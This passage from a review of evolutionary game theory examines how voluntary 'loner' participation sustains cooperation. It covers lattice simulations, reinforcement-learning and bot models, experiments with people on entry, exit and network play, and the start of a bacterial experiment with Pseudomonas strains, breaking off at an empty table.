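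Too much movement can also end coexistence. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* reports that in spatial rock-paper-scissors games, faster movement enlarges the spiral waves in which the species follow one another. Once the waves outgrow the lattice, two of the three species die out.

The timing of updates matters less. All players in Canova and Arenzon's simulations updated at once. On a full lattice, this only slightly lowered the value of b above which loners survive, from about 1.026 to 1.013.

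### Players who stay with a strategy that satisfies them

Under a win-stay-lose-learn rule, players imitate others only when their payoff falls short of a target, called their aspiration. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021) applied this rule to 10,000 players on a lattice in *Effects of Dynamic-Win-Stay-Lose-Learn model with voluntary participation in social dilemma*. A player whose payoff from its four games fell short of its aspiration could copy a random neighbour. After each round, each player's aspiration moved 5 per cent of the way towards the payoff it had just received.

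With σ = 0.3, a loner always earns 1.20, so loners never change strategy if aspirations start at or below that value. With a starting aspiration of 0.8, the population settled at 29 per cent cooperators, 44 per cent loners and 27 per cent defectors, whatever the value of b. The cycle contributes little to this coexistence, since many players keep the strategy they started with.

When aspirations start above 1.20, loners are dissatisfied at first and many switch strategies. As aspirations adjust, the remaining loners become satisfied, and defectors with low payoffs join them. Clusters of cooperators then expand, and few defectors remain.

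This result depends on the starting mixture. Shi and colleagues set both b and the initial aspiration to 1.6. When they started with 90 per cent cooperators, 9 per cent defectors and 1 per cent loners, the loners died out first and defectors took over. When they swapped the shares of cooperators and defectors, the cooperators died out first and loners took most of the lattice. The order of extinction therefore has the same consequences as on the random graph.

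The starting positions mattered too. In another test, 10 per cent of the players started as cooperators, 10 per cent as loners and the rest as defectors. When defectors separated the other two groups, the cooperators died out before the loners could reach them, but both groups survived when they started together in five clusters.

### Players who learn from their own rewards

In the models so far, players need to know what their neighbours earn. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, replaced imitation with learning from experience. Each player sees whether its cooperating neighbours outnumber its defecting ones, are equal in number or are fewer. For each of these situations, it keeps a score for every strategy and usually chooses the one with the highest score. After each round, it updates the score of the strategy it used:

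new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (payoff + γ × best score in the new situation).

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ determines how much future payoffs count. Zheng and colleagues used α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a lattice of 10,000 players. Players chose at random 1 per cent of the time, so no strategy could disappear permanently.

Cooperation required r to exceed about 3.29 in the compulsory game, compared with 4.59 when players imitated one another. With loners and σ = 1, the threshold fell to 2.02, almost the same as in Szabó and Hauert's voluntary game with imitation. The pattern on the lattice was different, with no obvious clusters of cooperators and no travelling waves.

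Cooperation returns more easily in Zheng and colleagues' model because a cooperator with only loners around it still receives r − 1, the payoff from contributing to a pool of its own. At r = 2.11 it earns 1.11, more than the loner's 1. In Szabó and Hauert's game, a player without partners earns only σ. Zheng and colleagues' cooperators therefore do not need a partner to outearn loners, which may be one reason they do not need clusters.

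Between r = 2.13 and r = 2.50, the share of cooperators fell as r rose and the pool became more productive, while loners stayed at about half of the population. The payoffs help to explain this, because defection becomes more profitable between r = 2 and r = 2.5, while staying out gives the highest payoff in the same neighbourhoods throughout. At r = 2.5, a defector with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours earns 5/5 = 1, as much as a loner. Zheng and colleagues found that players in this range waver between defecting and staying out. This makes their neighbours' future payoffs harder to predict, and an intermediate γ then produces the most cooperation.

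Outside this range, cooperation did best when players kept much of their past experience and gave weight to future rewards. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report the same tendency across several games. They also describe a rock-paper-scissors model in which learning where to move made extinction rare even when movement was fast. But they caution that behavioural experiments have not yet tested the models' basic assumptions enough, and that other learning rules may explain the same behaviour.

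### What coexistence needs

Cooperation can persist without a square lattice. In the prisoner's dilemma with imitation, however, players must keep mostly the same partners, because cooperators must benefit when their neighbours copy them. The shares of cooperators, defectors and loners stay steady only if different regions oscillate out of step, which a few per cent of random links can prevent. If the whole population oscillates together, the three strategies can still coexist, but only if the population is large enough or mutation brings lost strategies back.

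Defectors surrounded by loners also need some way to change, such as copying a neighbour with the same payoff, moving or mutating. Learning from rewards can sustain cooperation without clusters or waves, but the main evidence comes from a model in which a player who contributes alone already earns more than a loner.

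## How the density of loners shifts the balance between strategies

"Loner density" can mean the proportion of loners that imitation produces in the long run (the emergent share), their proportion at the start of a simulation (the starting share), or the proportion of players who remain loners whatever they or their neighbours earn (the imposed share). The emergent share cannot show what adding loners would do, because the same payoffs determine both that share and how many players cooperate.

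### How the shares move with r and b

In the lattice public goods game of Szabó and Hauert, loners make up about half of the population just above r = 2 and decline to zero at r = 4.6005. Over the same range, the share of defectors rises from near zero, while the share of cooperators varies little. The well-mixed equilibrium for groups of five shows the same pattern.

Comparing the strategies' shares across these values of r doesn't measure the effect of adding loners, because r changes all three shares at once. The cooperators' share of the lattice has almost no relationship to the loners' share, which might suggest that loners don't matter, yet without loners a lattice at r = 3 fills up with defectors. The cooperators' share among participants does rise as loners become more common, but that rise doesn't isolate the effect of loners either.

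In the prisoner's dilemma, Szabó and Hauert found that loners become more common and defectors less common as the temptation b rises. Canova and Arenzon report that, on a full lattice, cooperators become less common too. On the random regular graph, however, cooperators increase slightly once the shares begin to oscillate. Loners and cooperators are therefore negatively correlated on the lattice but positively correlated over part of the range on the random graph, although the strategies displace one another in the same order on both.

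Loner density also depends on defectors. Hauert notes, for example, that near r = 2 in the public goods game, a few defectors keep cooperators from replacing the loners.

### Why strengthening one strategy helps another

A simple model of the cycle explains most of these trends. Let x, y and z be the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners. Defectors displace cooperators at rate u, loners displace defectors at rate v, and cooperators displace loners at rate w. The shares then change as

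dx/dt = x(wz − uy), dy/dt = y(ux − vz), dz/dt = z(vy − wx).

All three stop changing when

x : y : z = v : w : u.

The loners' share thus depends on how fast defectors displace cooperators, and the cooperators' share depends on how fast loners displace defectors. If the three rates are equal, each strategy makes up a third of the population. Doubling u, which makes defectors stronger, raises loners to 50 per cent and lowers both cooperators and defectors to 25 per cent. This matches the effect of a higher b on the lattice.

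A more productive pool (a higher r) makes cooperators stronger against both other strategies, but most of the gain goes to defectors, who displace cooperators. If w doubles and u halves, for example, defectors rise from 33 to 57 per cent, while loners fall from 33 to 14 per cent and cooperators fall only from 33 to 29 per cent.

Szolnoki and Chen (2020), in *Strategy dependent learning activity in cyclic dominant systems*, tested whether this rule holds when players can copy in either direction, so that a cooperator may also become a loner. They used a lattice prisoner's dilemma with 640,000 players, b = 1.1 and K = 0.1. In each test, they made the players of one strategy less likely to copy any other strategy. This mainly increased the share of the strategy that displaces the one they had altered.

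| Players who copied others less often | What happened to the shares | Where the rule failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defectors rose, cooperators and loners fell | Strong slowing at σ = 0.85, where loners died out |
| Defectors | Loners rose | Low σ |
| Loners | Cooperators rose | High σ |

The rule failed only where the three strategies no longer coexisted. When loners died out, cooperators and defectors survived together. Cooperators normally can't survive without loners at b = 1.1, but making them slower to change strategy protected them enough to do so.

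The simple equations predict only part of this result. When cooperators are slower to become defectors, u falls, so loners should decline while defectors and cooperators increase. In the simulations, loners declined and defectors increased, but cooperators declined. The equations leave out moves against the main direction of the cycle, and Szolnoki and Chen slowed those moves as well.

The same rule held in two models without loners, one with defectors who disguise themselves and one with players who give up some of their payoff for information about their partners. The rule means that an intervention can raise the density of loners without helping cooperators. Making defectors more stubborn benefits loners, for example, while making loners more reluctant to join the game benefits cooperators.

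Weakening a strategy can even let it take over. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game*, trace this idea to Kei-ichi Tainaka's work on cyclic systems. In their lattice model, a version of Tit-for-Tat takes the loner's place in the cycle. Players who use it help cooperators and one another but not defectors.

When Tit-for-Tat players gave one another very little, cooperators quickly displaced most of them, and defectors then displaced the cooperators. Because the cooperators had died out, the few remaining clusters of Tit-for-Tat players could slowly spread through the defectors until they held the whole lattice. Loners usually win on the random graph in the same way. The total payoff was low because the Tit-for-Tat players gave one another so little.

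### What the loner's income does to the shares

In the well-mixed public goods game, raising the loner's income σ changes the mix of participants but leaves the loner density at its critical value. On a lattice, σ probably changes the loner density as well.

In Szabó and Hauert's public goods simulations, defectors vanished and loners approached half of the population as r fell towards 1 + σ. If the same happens at other values of σ, raising σ from 1 towards 2 at r = 3 would increase the loners' share to about half. Their share is lower at σ = 1 and r = 3 because it declines as r rises from 2. In the well-mixed game with groups of five, loners would stay at 46 per cent as σ rose. In both games, defectors would disappear as σ approached 2, the payoff from full cooperation.

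The lattice prisoner's dilemma is harder to predict. On a straight border, a cooperator earns 3(1 − σ) more than the loner opposite, and a loner earns 3σ more than the defector opposite. A higher σ therefore strengthens loners against both strategies. But with K = 0.1, a player who compares payoffs with a neighbour earning 0.46 more will copy that neighbour 99 per cent of the time. Both payoff differences exceed 0.46 when σ is between about 0.15 and 0.85, so σ hardly affects how straight borders move within this range.

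The loners' income σ matters more at the ragged edges of clusters. At b = 1.1, a defector with one cooperating neighbour, one loner neighbour and two defecting neighbours earns 1.1 + σ, while a loner earns 4σ. Loners can therefore displace the defector once σ exceeds 0.37, which protects the cooperator next to it. But a cooperator with the same neighbours earns only 1 + σ, so loners can displace it once σ exceeds 0.33. A higher income helps loners remove defectors at the edge of a cluster, but it also helps them remove exposed cooperators.

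### When the starting mix decides the winner

The starting share matters most when a population can end up in more than one lasting state. In *The Increased Risk of Joint Venture Promotes Social Cooperation*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2013) studied such a case in a large well-mixed population. Their public goods game can fail, and the contributions are then lost. Success is more likely when the group cooperates more, and loners avoid the risk by staying out.

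The risk can make full cooperation stable. Suppose five people play with r = 3 and the chance of success equals the fraction who contribute. If all five contribute, each earns 2. If one defects, that player's share of a successful project is 2.40, but the project succeeds only 80 per cent of the time, so the defector's expected payoff is 1.92, less than the 2 from contributing. Among four defectors, however, a single cooperator expects to lose 0.88, more than the 0.40 it would lose without the risk.

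Wu and colleagues compared three relationships between cooperation and success. In the demanding one, a group is likely to succeed only if nearly everyone contributes, while in the lenient one a moderate number of contributors is usually enough. The table lists the winners at an intermediate value of r.

| Starting population | Demanding | Linear | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperators | Cooperators | Cooperators | Cooperators and defectors |
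| Mostly loners | Cooperators | Cooperators | Cooperators and defectors |
| Equal shares | Cooperators | Loners | Cooperators and defectors |
| Mostly defectors | Loners | Loners | Loners |

In this model, starting with many loners helped cooperators, and the loners themselves died out. Populations that started with many defectors ended up with only defectors. A later surge of loners, however, could eliminate the cooperators. At a low r, loners won from most starting mixtures, while at a high r, cooperators won from nearly all of them.

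The starting share of loners often matters less on a large lattice. When loners died out on Canova and Arenzon's partly empty lattices, the final share of cooperators was almost unchanged, despite strong swings along the way. The starting mix of strategies can matter a great deal when players stop imitating once they are satisfied, as in the win-stay-lose-learn model.

### Loners who never change

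The most direct test is to add players who always stay out. In *Small Bots, Big Impact*, Sharma, Guo and colleagues (2023) did this in the prisoner's dilemma with bots programmed never to play. Ordinary players could copy the bots, which never changed strategy.

In a well-mixed population, these permanent loners did not help. Let ρ be the number of permanent loners for each ordinary player, z the share of loners among ordinary players, and g the cost of cooperation divided by its net benefit. From the payoffs, a defector then earns

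g(1 − z)/(1 + ρ)

more than a cooperator. Adding one permanent loner for each ordinary player halves this advantage, but no number of them can make it negative.

On a lattice of 10,000 sites with g = 0.5 and K = 0.1, the three strategies coexisted in the usual cycle when there were no permanent loners. When permanent loners occupied 10 per cent of the sites, the cycle continued with fewer defectors. At 40 per cent, defectors died out and cooperators displaced nearly all the ordinary loners, except those whom permanent loners had cut off. At 50 per cent, defectors died out sooner, but cooperators could not spread as far.

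Ordinary loners cannot displace defectors until they spread to sites next to them, a limitation that permanent loners remove. If permanent loners occupy 10 per cent of sites at random, 34 per cent of players have at least one as a neighbour. If they occupy 40 per cent, the share rises to 87 per cent, so most defectors always have a loner to copy.

The percolation threshold probably explains why 50 per cent is too high a density of permanent loners. When loners hold 40 per cent of the sites, ordinary players hold 60 per cent, just above the 59 per cent they need to form a connected network across the lattice. When loners hold 50 per cent, ordinary players are split into separate pockets, and cooperators can take over a pocket only if some of them survive there.

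The small lattice made extinction by chance more likely, but its size alone does not explain why defectors disappeared, since all three strategies survived on the same lattice without permanent loners. The result also depends on players responding strongly to payoffs. When Sharma and colleagues weakened that response, loners came to dominate, because players often copied permanent loners by chance, while permanent loners never copied anyone.

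Sharma and colleagues did not test public goods games, but the critical density suggests how permanent loners would affect a well-mixed one. Suppose that ordinary players switch only to strategies with a higher average payoff, and that N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1. As long as permanent loners make up less than 46 per cent of the population, they replace voluntary loners and the equilibrium does not change. Above 46 per cent, cooperating always earns more than defecting, so defectors disappear. The remaining voluntary loners join the game because cooperating earns more than σ.

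| Permanent loners | All loners | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| 30% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Permanent loners also raise the earnings of ordinary players. When they make up 50 per cent of the population, ordinary players find at least one partner 94 per cent of the time and earn 1.94 on average, compared with 1 at the equilibrium without permanent loners. Voluntary loners cannot produce this gain because they return to the game when it becomes profitable.

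### Empty sites

An empty site also separates players, but it gives its neighbour nothing, whereas a loner in the prisoner's dilemma gives its neighbour σ. More importantly, players cannot copy an empty site. A permanent loner stays in place like an empty site, but a neighbouring defector can copy it and become a loner.

Even without loners, some empty sites help cooperators. Canova and Arenzon found that, at b = 1.01, the share of cooperators among the players peaks when an intermediate fraction of the lattice is occupied. As b approaches the highest value at which cooperators survive, the peak moves towards the percolation threshold of 59 per cent. Near this threshold, the occupied sites form a thin, branching network in which cooperators have enough connections to support one another but defectors have few routes into their clusters.

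*If players are sparse social dilemmas are too* (2012) also concludes that cooperation does best close to the percolation threshold, in both public goods games and two-player games. According to *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015), the exact optimal occupation density depends on the copying rule and is closer to the threshold when copying involves chance.

The benefits of empty sites and loners are not simply additive. When 65 per cent of the lattice sites were occupied, loners died out at a low temptation to defect, b. Raising b brought back both loners and cooperators, and the share of cooperators reached a second peak near b = 1.7.

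Canova and Arenzon argue that this happens because a higher b lets defectors push their borders past the empty sites and form larger connected areas, in which loners can spread.

When 35 to 40 per cent of the lattice is empty, the empty sites keep ordinary loners away from defectors, so the loners die out. Permanent loners at the same density eliminate the defectors instead, because most defectors already have a permanent loner next to them.

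### Whether an intermediate density is best

On a lattice, cooperators do best at an intermediate density of permanent loners. Among the densities that Sharma and colleagues describe in detail, 40 per cent produced the most cooperation among ordinary players, and 50 per cent was already too high. In the well-mixed public goods game, by contrast, any density above 46 per cent leads all ordinary players to cooperate. An intermediate density is best there only because each additional permanent loner leaves one fewer player who could cooperate.

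The emergent density of loners has no comparable optimum. In the well-mixed game with σ = 1, cooperators are about as common at r = 3 as at r = 4, although there are more than twice as many loners at r = 3. A population cannot move from one density to the other unless the game changes.

Players may also abstain only some of the time. In *Cooperation in the spatial prisoner’s dilemma game with probabilistic abstention*, Cardinot, Griffith and colleagues (2018) gave each player on a lattice a strategy, either cooperation or defection, and a separate probability of abstaining from each game. Players copied both from successful neighbours. With σ = 0.4, populations that started with a range of probabilities cooperated more than populations in which each player initially either always played or always abstained.

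Both kinds of population began with an average abstention rate of 50 per cent, so the difference came from how abstention was spread among the players. Players who always abstained usually died out when b was below 1.9 and σ below 0.8. Cardinot and colleagues explain that partial abstention protects cooperators from defectors early on, before clusters have formed. Later it hinders them, because cooperators who still refuse some games also miss chances to cooperate with one another, and defectors usually survive alongside them.

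## What experiments with people show

The loner models depend on people leaving a game full of defectors and returning when few others are playing. The lattice models also depend on people copying neighbours with higher payoffs. In experiments, people leave and return much as the models predict, but there is less evidence that they copy higher earners.

### Students who could stay out

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, tested the cycle with 280 first-semester biology students in Bonn, Hamburg and Kiel. The students each started with €10 and played in 20 groups of 14. Semmann's doctoral dissertation, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), describes the experiment in full.

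In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six of the 14 students. Each of the six chose between joining a public goods game and taking €1.25. Those who joined then decided whether to contribute €1.25 to a pool, without knowing how many others had joined. The computer multiplied the pool by 3.6 and divided it equally among everyone who had joined. Anyone who joined alone received the loner's €1.25. If one contribution counts as 1, this is the loner game with N = 6, r = 3.6 and σ = 1.

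The students sat between partitions, answered with silent switches and did not know how many rounds they would play. After each round, a screen showed all 14 how many players had stayed out, contributed or defected, and what each choice had earned. Nobody could build a reputation or punish anyone. The experimenters also told the students that some players were recordings from earlier sessions, to make the population seem larger.

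For the first seven rounds, the screen showed invented decisions that made one strategy look the most common. The table gives that strategy's average share on the screen and the students' most common real choice in round eight.

| Strategy that looked most common | Groups | Share on the screen | Most common choice in round eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors | 6 | 64% | Staying out |
| Loners | 6 | 79% | Cooperating |
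| Cooperators | 8 | 61% | Defecting |

To keep the students from noticing, the experimenters made sure that each player could find their own choice on the screen. The exception was a display of six loners, which a student who had joined would take to mean that nobody else had joined.

All three results fit the cycle, but the return from loners to cooperators does not look like imitation. When players copy one another, rare cooperators among loners spread very slowly. Here cooperation was the most common choice by round eight, although the screen had shown hardly any cooperators to copy. The students may have worked out that contributing pays in a small group, which would be closer to best-reply learning. They may also have acted as people usually do at the start of a public goods game, when many contribute because nobody has exploited them yet. We cannot tell these explanations apart from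 the responses to the staged displays.

From round eight, the screen displayed the real decisions. When the most common strategy changed from one round to the next, the predicted successor took over significantly more often than the other strategy. Semmann also aligned the 20 groups at the first peak of each strategy and found that the average shares then rose and fell in the predicted order. The groups' cycles gradually became unsynchronized, so the average over all groups was steady, much like the average over distant patches of a lattice. In the last 30 rounds it stayed close to 32 per cent loners, 30 per cent cooperators and 38 per cent defectors.

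### What the loners changed

Over the 50 rounds with real displays, participants chose to stay out 33 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent at the model's equilibrium. Among those who joined, 43 per cent contributed, compared with a predicted 38 per cent.

Defectors earned €1.46 on average and cooperators €1.32, a gap of only €0.14, although a defector earned €1.25 more than a cooperator in the same group. The gap narrowed in the way that Hauert and colleagues explain with Simpson's paradox. Their formula for the defector's advantage also gives €0.14 when six people are invited, r is 3.6 and 33 per cent are loners. In a full group of six, a player would gain €0.50 by defecting, so the loners removed about 70 per cent of the incentive to defect.

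But defecting still earned slightly more than cooperating, so players who responded only to payoffs would have contributed less and less. The students' contributions did not decline in this way, so something besides group size must have supported cooperation.

The students, including those who stayed out, earned an average of about €1.35 per game. This was slightly more than the €1.25 for staying out, but far less than the €3.25 under full cooperation. The well-mixed model predicts a long-run average equal to the loner's income.

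The experiment had no compulsory version, so Semmann and colleagues compare their result with earlier public goods experiments, in which cooperation usually drops to almost zero. Another experiment in the dissertation makes that comparison less certain. It put 120 students into groups of six with no way to opt out, and doubled the contributions instead of multiplying them by 3.6. In the test rounds where the students played under names that would never affect their reputation, they still contributed 44 per cent of the time in one treatment and 48 per cent in the other. Semmann suggests that cooperation in these rounds may have been higher because reputation mattered at other times in the same sessions. Even so, it is unclear whether the loner option caused the 43 per cent contribution rate in the voluntary game.

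In 2010, My and Chalvignac studied a repeated game in which players could take a fixed payoff before each round of contributions. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) report in *Entry or Exit?* that this option had a weak but positive effect on contributions compared with a standard public goods game.

### Changing the loner's income

*Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* describes an experiment in which 90 undergraduates at Wenzhou University played repeated games in groups of five, with different values of σ and r. Loners became more common as σ rose, whereas the replicator dynamics predict that a higher σ leaves the number of loners unchanged and raises the share of cooperators among participants to σ/(r − 1).

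One explanation is that people do not always choose the strategy that pays best. If players choose each strategy with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/0.5), a strategy that earns 0.50 more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The table compares the equilibrium under this rule with the replicator equilibrium and with the students' choices. L, C and D stand for loners, cooperators and defectors.

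| σ | r | Replicator dynamics | Noisy choice | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 46% L, 13% C, 40% D | 23% L, 30% C, 47% D | Defectors most common |
| 1.5 | 3 | 46% L, 40% C, 13% D | 53% L, 25% C, 22% D | Loners most common |
| 2.5 | 3 | Loners only | 75% L, 15% C, 10% D | Loners dominant, all three present |
| 2.5 | 6 | Cooperators only | 10% L, 59% C, 31% D | Shift towards cooperators, all three present |

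At σ = 0.5 the replicator equilibrium has only slightly more loners than defectors, so the students' reversed order is weak evidence against it. The result at σ = 2.5 and r = 3 is much stronger evidence, because some students still joined and contributed even though loners earn more than the 2 that each player would earn under full cooperation.

The shift towards cooperation at r = 6 is little evidence about the effect of loners, because in a group of five each contribution then returns 6/5 = 1.20 to the contributor, so there is no longer a social dilemma. Surprisingly, some students still defected or stayed out.

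Noisy choice reproduces the order of the strategies in all four cases because noisy players both cooperate and defect even when one earns more. The loner density is then no longer fixed, so a higher σ can lead more people to opt out of the game. The same amount of noise also brings the model closer to the German experiment. The noisy model gives 29 per cent loners, 30 per cent cooperators and 41 per cent defectors, and the students' shares were 33, 29 and 38 per cent. The replicator equilibrium has 42, 22 and 36 per cent.

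Other explanations would produce a similar pattern. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* attributes the wide coexistence to bounded rationality and emotions. Some people may also contribute because they think it right, whatever the size of the group. If 40 per cent of participants always contribute, joining at r = 3 earns 0.80 on average, so people would join if a loner's income were 0.5 and leave if it were 1.5. The students may also have had too few rounds to reach an equilibrium. The averages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

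### Refusing to join and threatening to leave

Loners refuse to play before the game starts, but people can often wait to see what their partners contribute and then leave. Nosenzo and Tufano (2017) tested these two options separately in *The effect of voluntary participation on cooperation*.

Pairs of strangers played the game once. Each person had 20 tokens. A token was worth 3 points to its owner if kept and 2 points to each player if contributed. Two people who contributed nothing earned 60 points each, and two who contributed everything earned 80. One group of participants had to play. In the entry treatment, people could take 61 points instead of playing. In the exit treatment, they chose their contributions, saw what the other had contributed, and could then cancel the game. If either person refused to play or cancelled, both received 61 points.

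| Treatment | Average contribution | Contributed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | 22% | 43% |
| Entry, outside payoff 61 | 22% | 50% |
| Entry, outside payoff 70 | 22% | 53% |
| Exit, outside payoff 61 | 47% | 25% |

The option to refuse beforehand had no effect. Nosenzo and Tufano had expected cooperators to join more often than free-riders, because people tend to assume that others are like themselves. In an earlier game, cooperators did expect more cooperation than free-riders, 48 per cent against 31 per cent, but they were no more likely to join. Only willingness to take risks predicted who joined. With an outside payoff of 70 points, half of the participants stayed out, and contributions among the rest still averaged 22 per cent.

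The loner model predicts this for pairs, where a refusal only cancels the game. The entry result is therefore not evidence against the model in larger groups.

The exit option worked as a threat. People who had contributed more than their partner cancelled the game in 80 per cent of cases, while those who had contributed the same or less went ahead with it in 90 per cent. Participants seem to have expected this and contributed more.

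People also cancelled so often that the exit option barely changed average earnings. At least one person cancelled in 76 per cent of pairs, and earnings averaged 64.6 points, compared with 64.5 in the compulsory game. The exit option raised the contributions people offered, and the pairs that went ahead contributed about 82 per cent of their tokens. But so few pairs went ahead that only about 19 per cent of all tokens reached the public good, compared with 22 per cent in the compulsory game. Nosenzo and Tufano caution that the result for earnings may depend on the outside payoff and on people playing only once.

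### When refusing beforehand does help

Mori, Hanaki and Kameda (2024), in *An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration*, found that letting people choose beforehand whether to stay out can also raise cooperation. Their 191 participants played in groups of five. Each contributor gave up 10 points, and everyone in the group gained 30 points if at least two, four or five members contributed, depending on the condition. If too few contributed, the contributors lost their 10 points. People who stayed out gained a guaranteed 10 points.

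When people could choose not to take part, the share of contributors within groups rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. Where success required all five members to contribute, 30 per cent of groups would have succeeded under compulsory participation and nearly all under voluntary participation. People who expected little cooperation tended to stay out, and some who would have defected in the compulsory game became more optimistic and contributed.

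Loners helped here by taking pessimists out of the game. They did not make the groups smaller, because the computer always formed groups of five from those who joined. Removing pessimists works better with a threshold than in the game Nosenzo and Tufano used, because a person who expects enough others to contribute may gain by contributing too. When all five contributions are necessary, nobody can free-ride, so anyone who does not want to contribute does better by staying out.

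The benefit depended on loners having no effect on the group. In another experiment with a threshold of four, Mori and colleagues counted each loner as half a member or a full member when calculating whether enough people had contributed. Counting loners as half members raised the share who stayed out from 29 to 66 per cent, and the success rate fell sharply. This supports Mathew and Boyd's point about public goods that nobody can really leave.

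Voluntary participation also changes how well incentives work. In *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, 144 people played in groups of six whose members changed after every round. Punishment raised cooperation more than rewards did when participation was compulsory, but rewards raised it more when people could leave. In Sasaki and colleagues' model, by contrast, the option to leave helps penalties much more than it helps rewards.

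### Fixed networks without loners

All these experiments used randomly formed groups or pairs. No experiment, even in recent work, seems to have let people on a lattice or another fixed network become loners. In *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (2026), for example, participants can leave a common project, but they make that choice in groups of three contributors and one other player. The nearest evidence from people on the lattice results for loners therefore comes from networks where everyone has to play.

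Experiments with people give little support to the idea that a lattice alone protects cooperators. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had people play the prisoner's dilemma on a lattice comparable in size to those in simulations. Cooperation declined to about 20 per cent, a level typical of public goods experiments without a lattice. *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma* reports a larger experiment with 1,229 people. Cooperation was the same on a lattice as on a scale-free network, where a few players have many neighbours and most have few, and was similar to the level in unstructured populations.

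In public goods games, cooperation may even do slightly worse on a lattice than on a random network. In *Freedom of choice adds value to public goods* (2020), Shi, Romić and colleagues placed students in Kunming on a lattice of 49 players or on random networks. Each player with four neighbours took part in five overlapping games with r = 4. When players had to divide their contributions equally among these games, about half contributed. Contributions declined over 50 rounds on the lattice but rose on the random network where everyone had four neighbours. Each version ran only twice, so the difference may not be reliable, but it is the opposite of what clustering should produce. Players who did not contribute still received a share of the pools, so they were defectors, not loners.

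People can sustain cooperation on fixed networks if its benefit is large enough relative to its cost. In *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, people sat on a ring, with the same number of neighbours on each side, and chose one action towards all of them. Cooperation lasted when the benefit to each neighbour, divided by the cost of providing it, exceeded the number of neighbours. With four neighbours, the benefit therefore has to be more than four times the cost. In Hauert and Szabó's lattice simulations, it has to be about 48 times the cost without loners and only twice the cost with them. People may therefore need loners less than imitating players do, but with four neighbours, loners could still make a difference when the benefit is between two and four times the cost.

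Giving people more control over their relationships has a much larger effect than changing the shape of the network. When Shi, Romić and colleagues let players decide how to divide their contributions among the games, participation rose from about 50 per cent to more than 80 per cent in the first round. Kobe University (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment by Danyang Jia and colleagues, part of a study with over 2,000 students. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 14 per cent to more than 80 per cent when players could choose a separate action for each neighbour.

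Loners in the lattice models can only refuse all their neighbours at once, including the cooperators. People who can withhold cooperation from one defector have less reason to leave the game altogether. If an experiment allowed this, few people might choose to be loners, and loners might hardly be needed to maintain cooperation.

### Whether people copy higher earners

Simulated players copy neighbours who earn more, but people seem to respond more to what their neighbours do than to what they earn. In the experiment with 1,229 people, players were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round. The paper concludes that players did not consider their neighbours' payoffs.

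Shi, Romić and colleagues found the same kind of response. With fixed contributions, about 60 per cent of players contributed after a round in which all four neighbours had done so, compared with 30 to 40 per cent after a round in which none had. Social scientists call people who respond this way conditional cooperators.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, found that people playing a prisoner's dilemma changed their strategies in much the same way whether or not their neighbours stayed the same. This should have made a difference if people imitated their neighbours as the models assume. The study analysed the decisions of 400 people, in fifteen groups with fixed neighbours on a small lattice and ten groups with new neighbours after each interaction. The players did not follow the rules that usually promote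 cooperation in theoretical models in either setting.

People do sometimes copy success, however. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, compared two versions of a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, only one of which let players see what their neighbours earned. Overall cooperation and payoffs did not differ significantly between the versions. But when a co-player had earned more, players tended to switch to that co-player's action, and the size of the payoff difference was related to how they switched. In this experiment, imitation was too weak, or too mixed with other motives, to change the overall level of cooperation.

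Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what players could see and how the researchers analysed their choices. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* suggests controlling the information players receive, or recording what they ask to see. Players need to know what others earn to imitate them, but not to compare their own payoff with a target.

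The exact learning rule matters less for the loner cycle in a well-mixed population than it does on a lattice. The German students went through the cycle although they probably did not rely on imitation. On a lattice, a defector on the straight border of a cooperative cluster has only one cooperating neighbour. If the defector responds to how many neighbours cooperate, it has little reason to change, even if that neighbour earns twice as much.

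A direct test would compare a lattice with and without the loner option, with the benefit set at, for example, three times the cost. The imitation models predict that cooperators disappear without loners and survive with them. Simulations need many thousands of players to keep any of the three strategies from dying out by chance. An experiment might need fewer because people, unlike simulated imitators, can return to a strategy that nobody around them is using, as the students did when the screen showed almost only loners.

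## What experiments with bacteria show

A small flask of bacteria holds many millions of players, far more than any experiment with people. Bacteria inherit their strategies rather than choosing or copying them, and a strategy becomes more common when the cells that carry it grow faster. The replicator dynamics describe this process.

In *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity*, Inglis, Biernaskie and colleagues (2016) set up the loner game with three strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. This bacterium needs iron, and when iron is scarce it releases pyoverdine, a molecule that binds iron. Any cell with the matching receptor can then take up the iron, even if it didn't make the pyoverdine.

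The cooperators were a standard laboratory strain, PAO1, which makes pyoverdine. The defectors were a mutant of PAO1 that has the receptor for pyoverdine but doesn't make any. For the loner, Inglis and colleagues tested six strains from patients and the environment, each of which makes a different kind of pyoverdine than PAO1 does. Only one, ATCC 013, lost to the cooperator and beat the defector.

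### The pairwise contests

Each contest lasted 24 hours in shaken medium. Relative fitness is the factor by which the ratio of one strain to the other changes in that time. A strain with a relative fitness of 1.60 that starts at 50 per cent of the population ends at 62 per cent.

| Contest | Iron-poor medium | Iron-rich medium |
|---|---|---|
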